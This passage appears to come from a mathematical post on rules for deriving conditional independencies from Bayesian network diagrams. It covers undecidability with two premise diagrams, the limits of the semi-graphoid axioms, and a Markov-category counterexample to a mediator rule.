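D-separation gives a fast test of an exact rule with one premise diagram. With two or more, *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (Li, 2024) proves that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This rules out Kosoy's suggestion that a bounded number of basic moves might be enough for every deduction. The theorem also implies that someone could construct two diagrams for which the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove whether the diagrams imply a particular independence.

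A complete list of rules is impossible too, even an infinite one that a computer could generate. If we had such a list, we could try every sequence of rules while also searching for counterexamples with two values per variable, then three, and so on. One of the two searches would always finish, so the problem would be decidable after all.

The published list is also missing some rules that are easy to prove, such as the independent mediators rule with the blanket premise. We can write each of its four premises as a diagram over all four variables that omits a single arrow. On exact diagrams, the published rules can derive only what follows from the *semi-graphoid axioms*, which are contraction and a few simpler properties of independence. For single variables, these axioms can combine two statements only if their pairs share exactly one variable, as (X, Y) and (X, W) do. The four premises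 concern only the pairs (M, N) and (X1, X2), so the axioms can't combine any of them. The rule still holds with K = 1.

Kosoy also asked whether the rules can be derived in category theory. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he had heard a Bayes net described as a functor (a structure-preserving map) into a category of random processes. Kosoy thought this was probably right, but wanted to know whether the rules follow from identities that hold in every *Markov category*. A Markov category is an abstract setting in which we can chain random processes and copy their outputs, but the processes need not have numerical probabilities. Lorxus reported a short derivation of the joint independence rule.

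Kosoy suspected that fewer rules might hold in this setting, and she was right, because the repaired mediator rule fails in the Markov category that records only which outcomes are possible. Two variables are independent in that category if every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other. Let M and N be 0 or 1 in any combination. X1 can be 1 only if M and N are both 1, and X2 can be 1 only if both are 0, but neither has to be 1. All four premises hold. For instance, if M is 0, X1 must be 0, which places no restriction on X2. But X1 and X2 can each be 1, though never at the same time, so they aren't independent. So no derivation that works in every Markov category can prove the rule.
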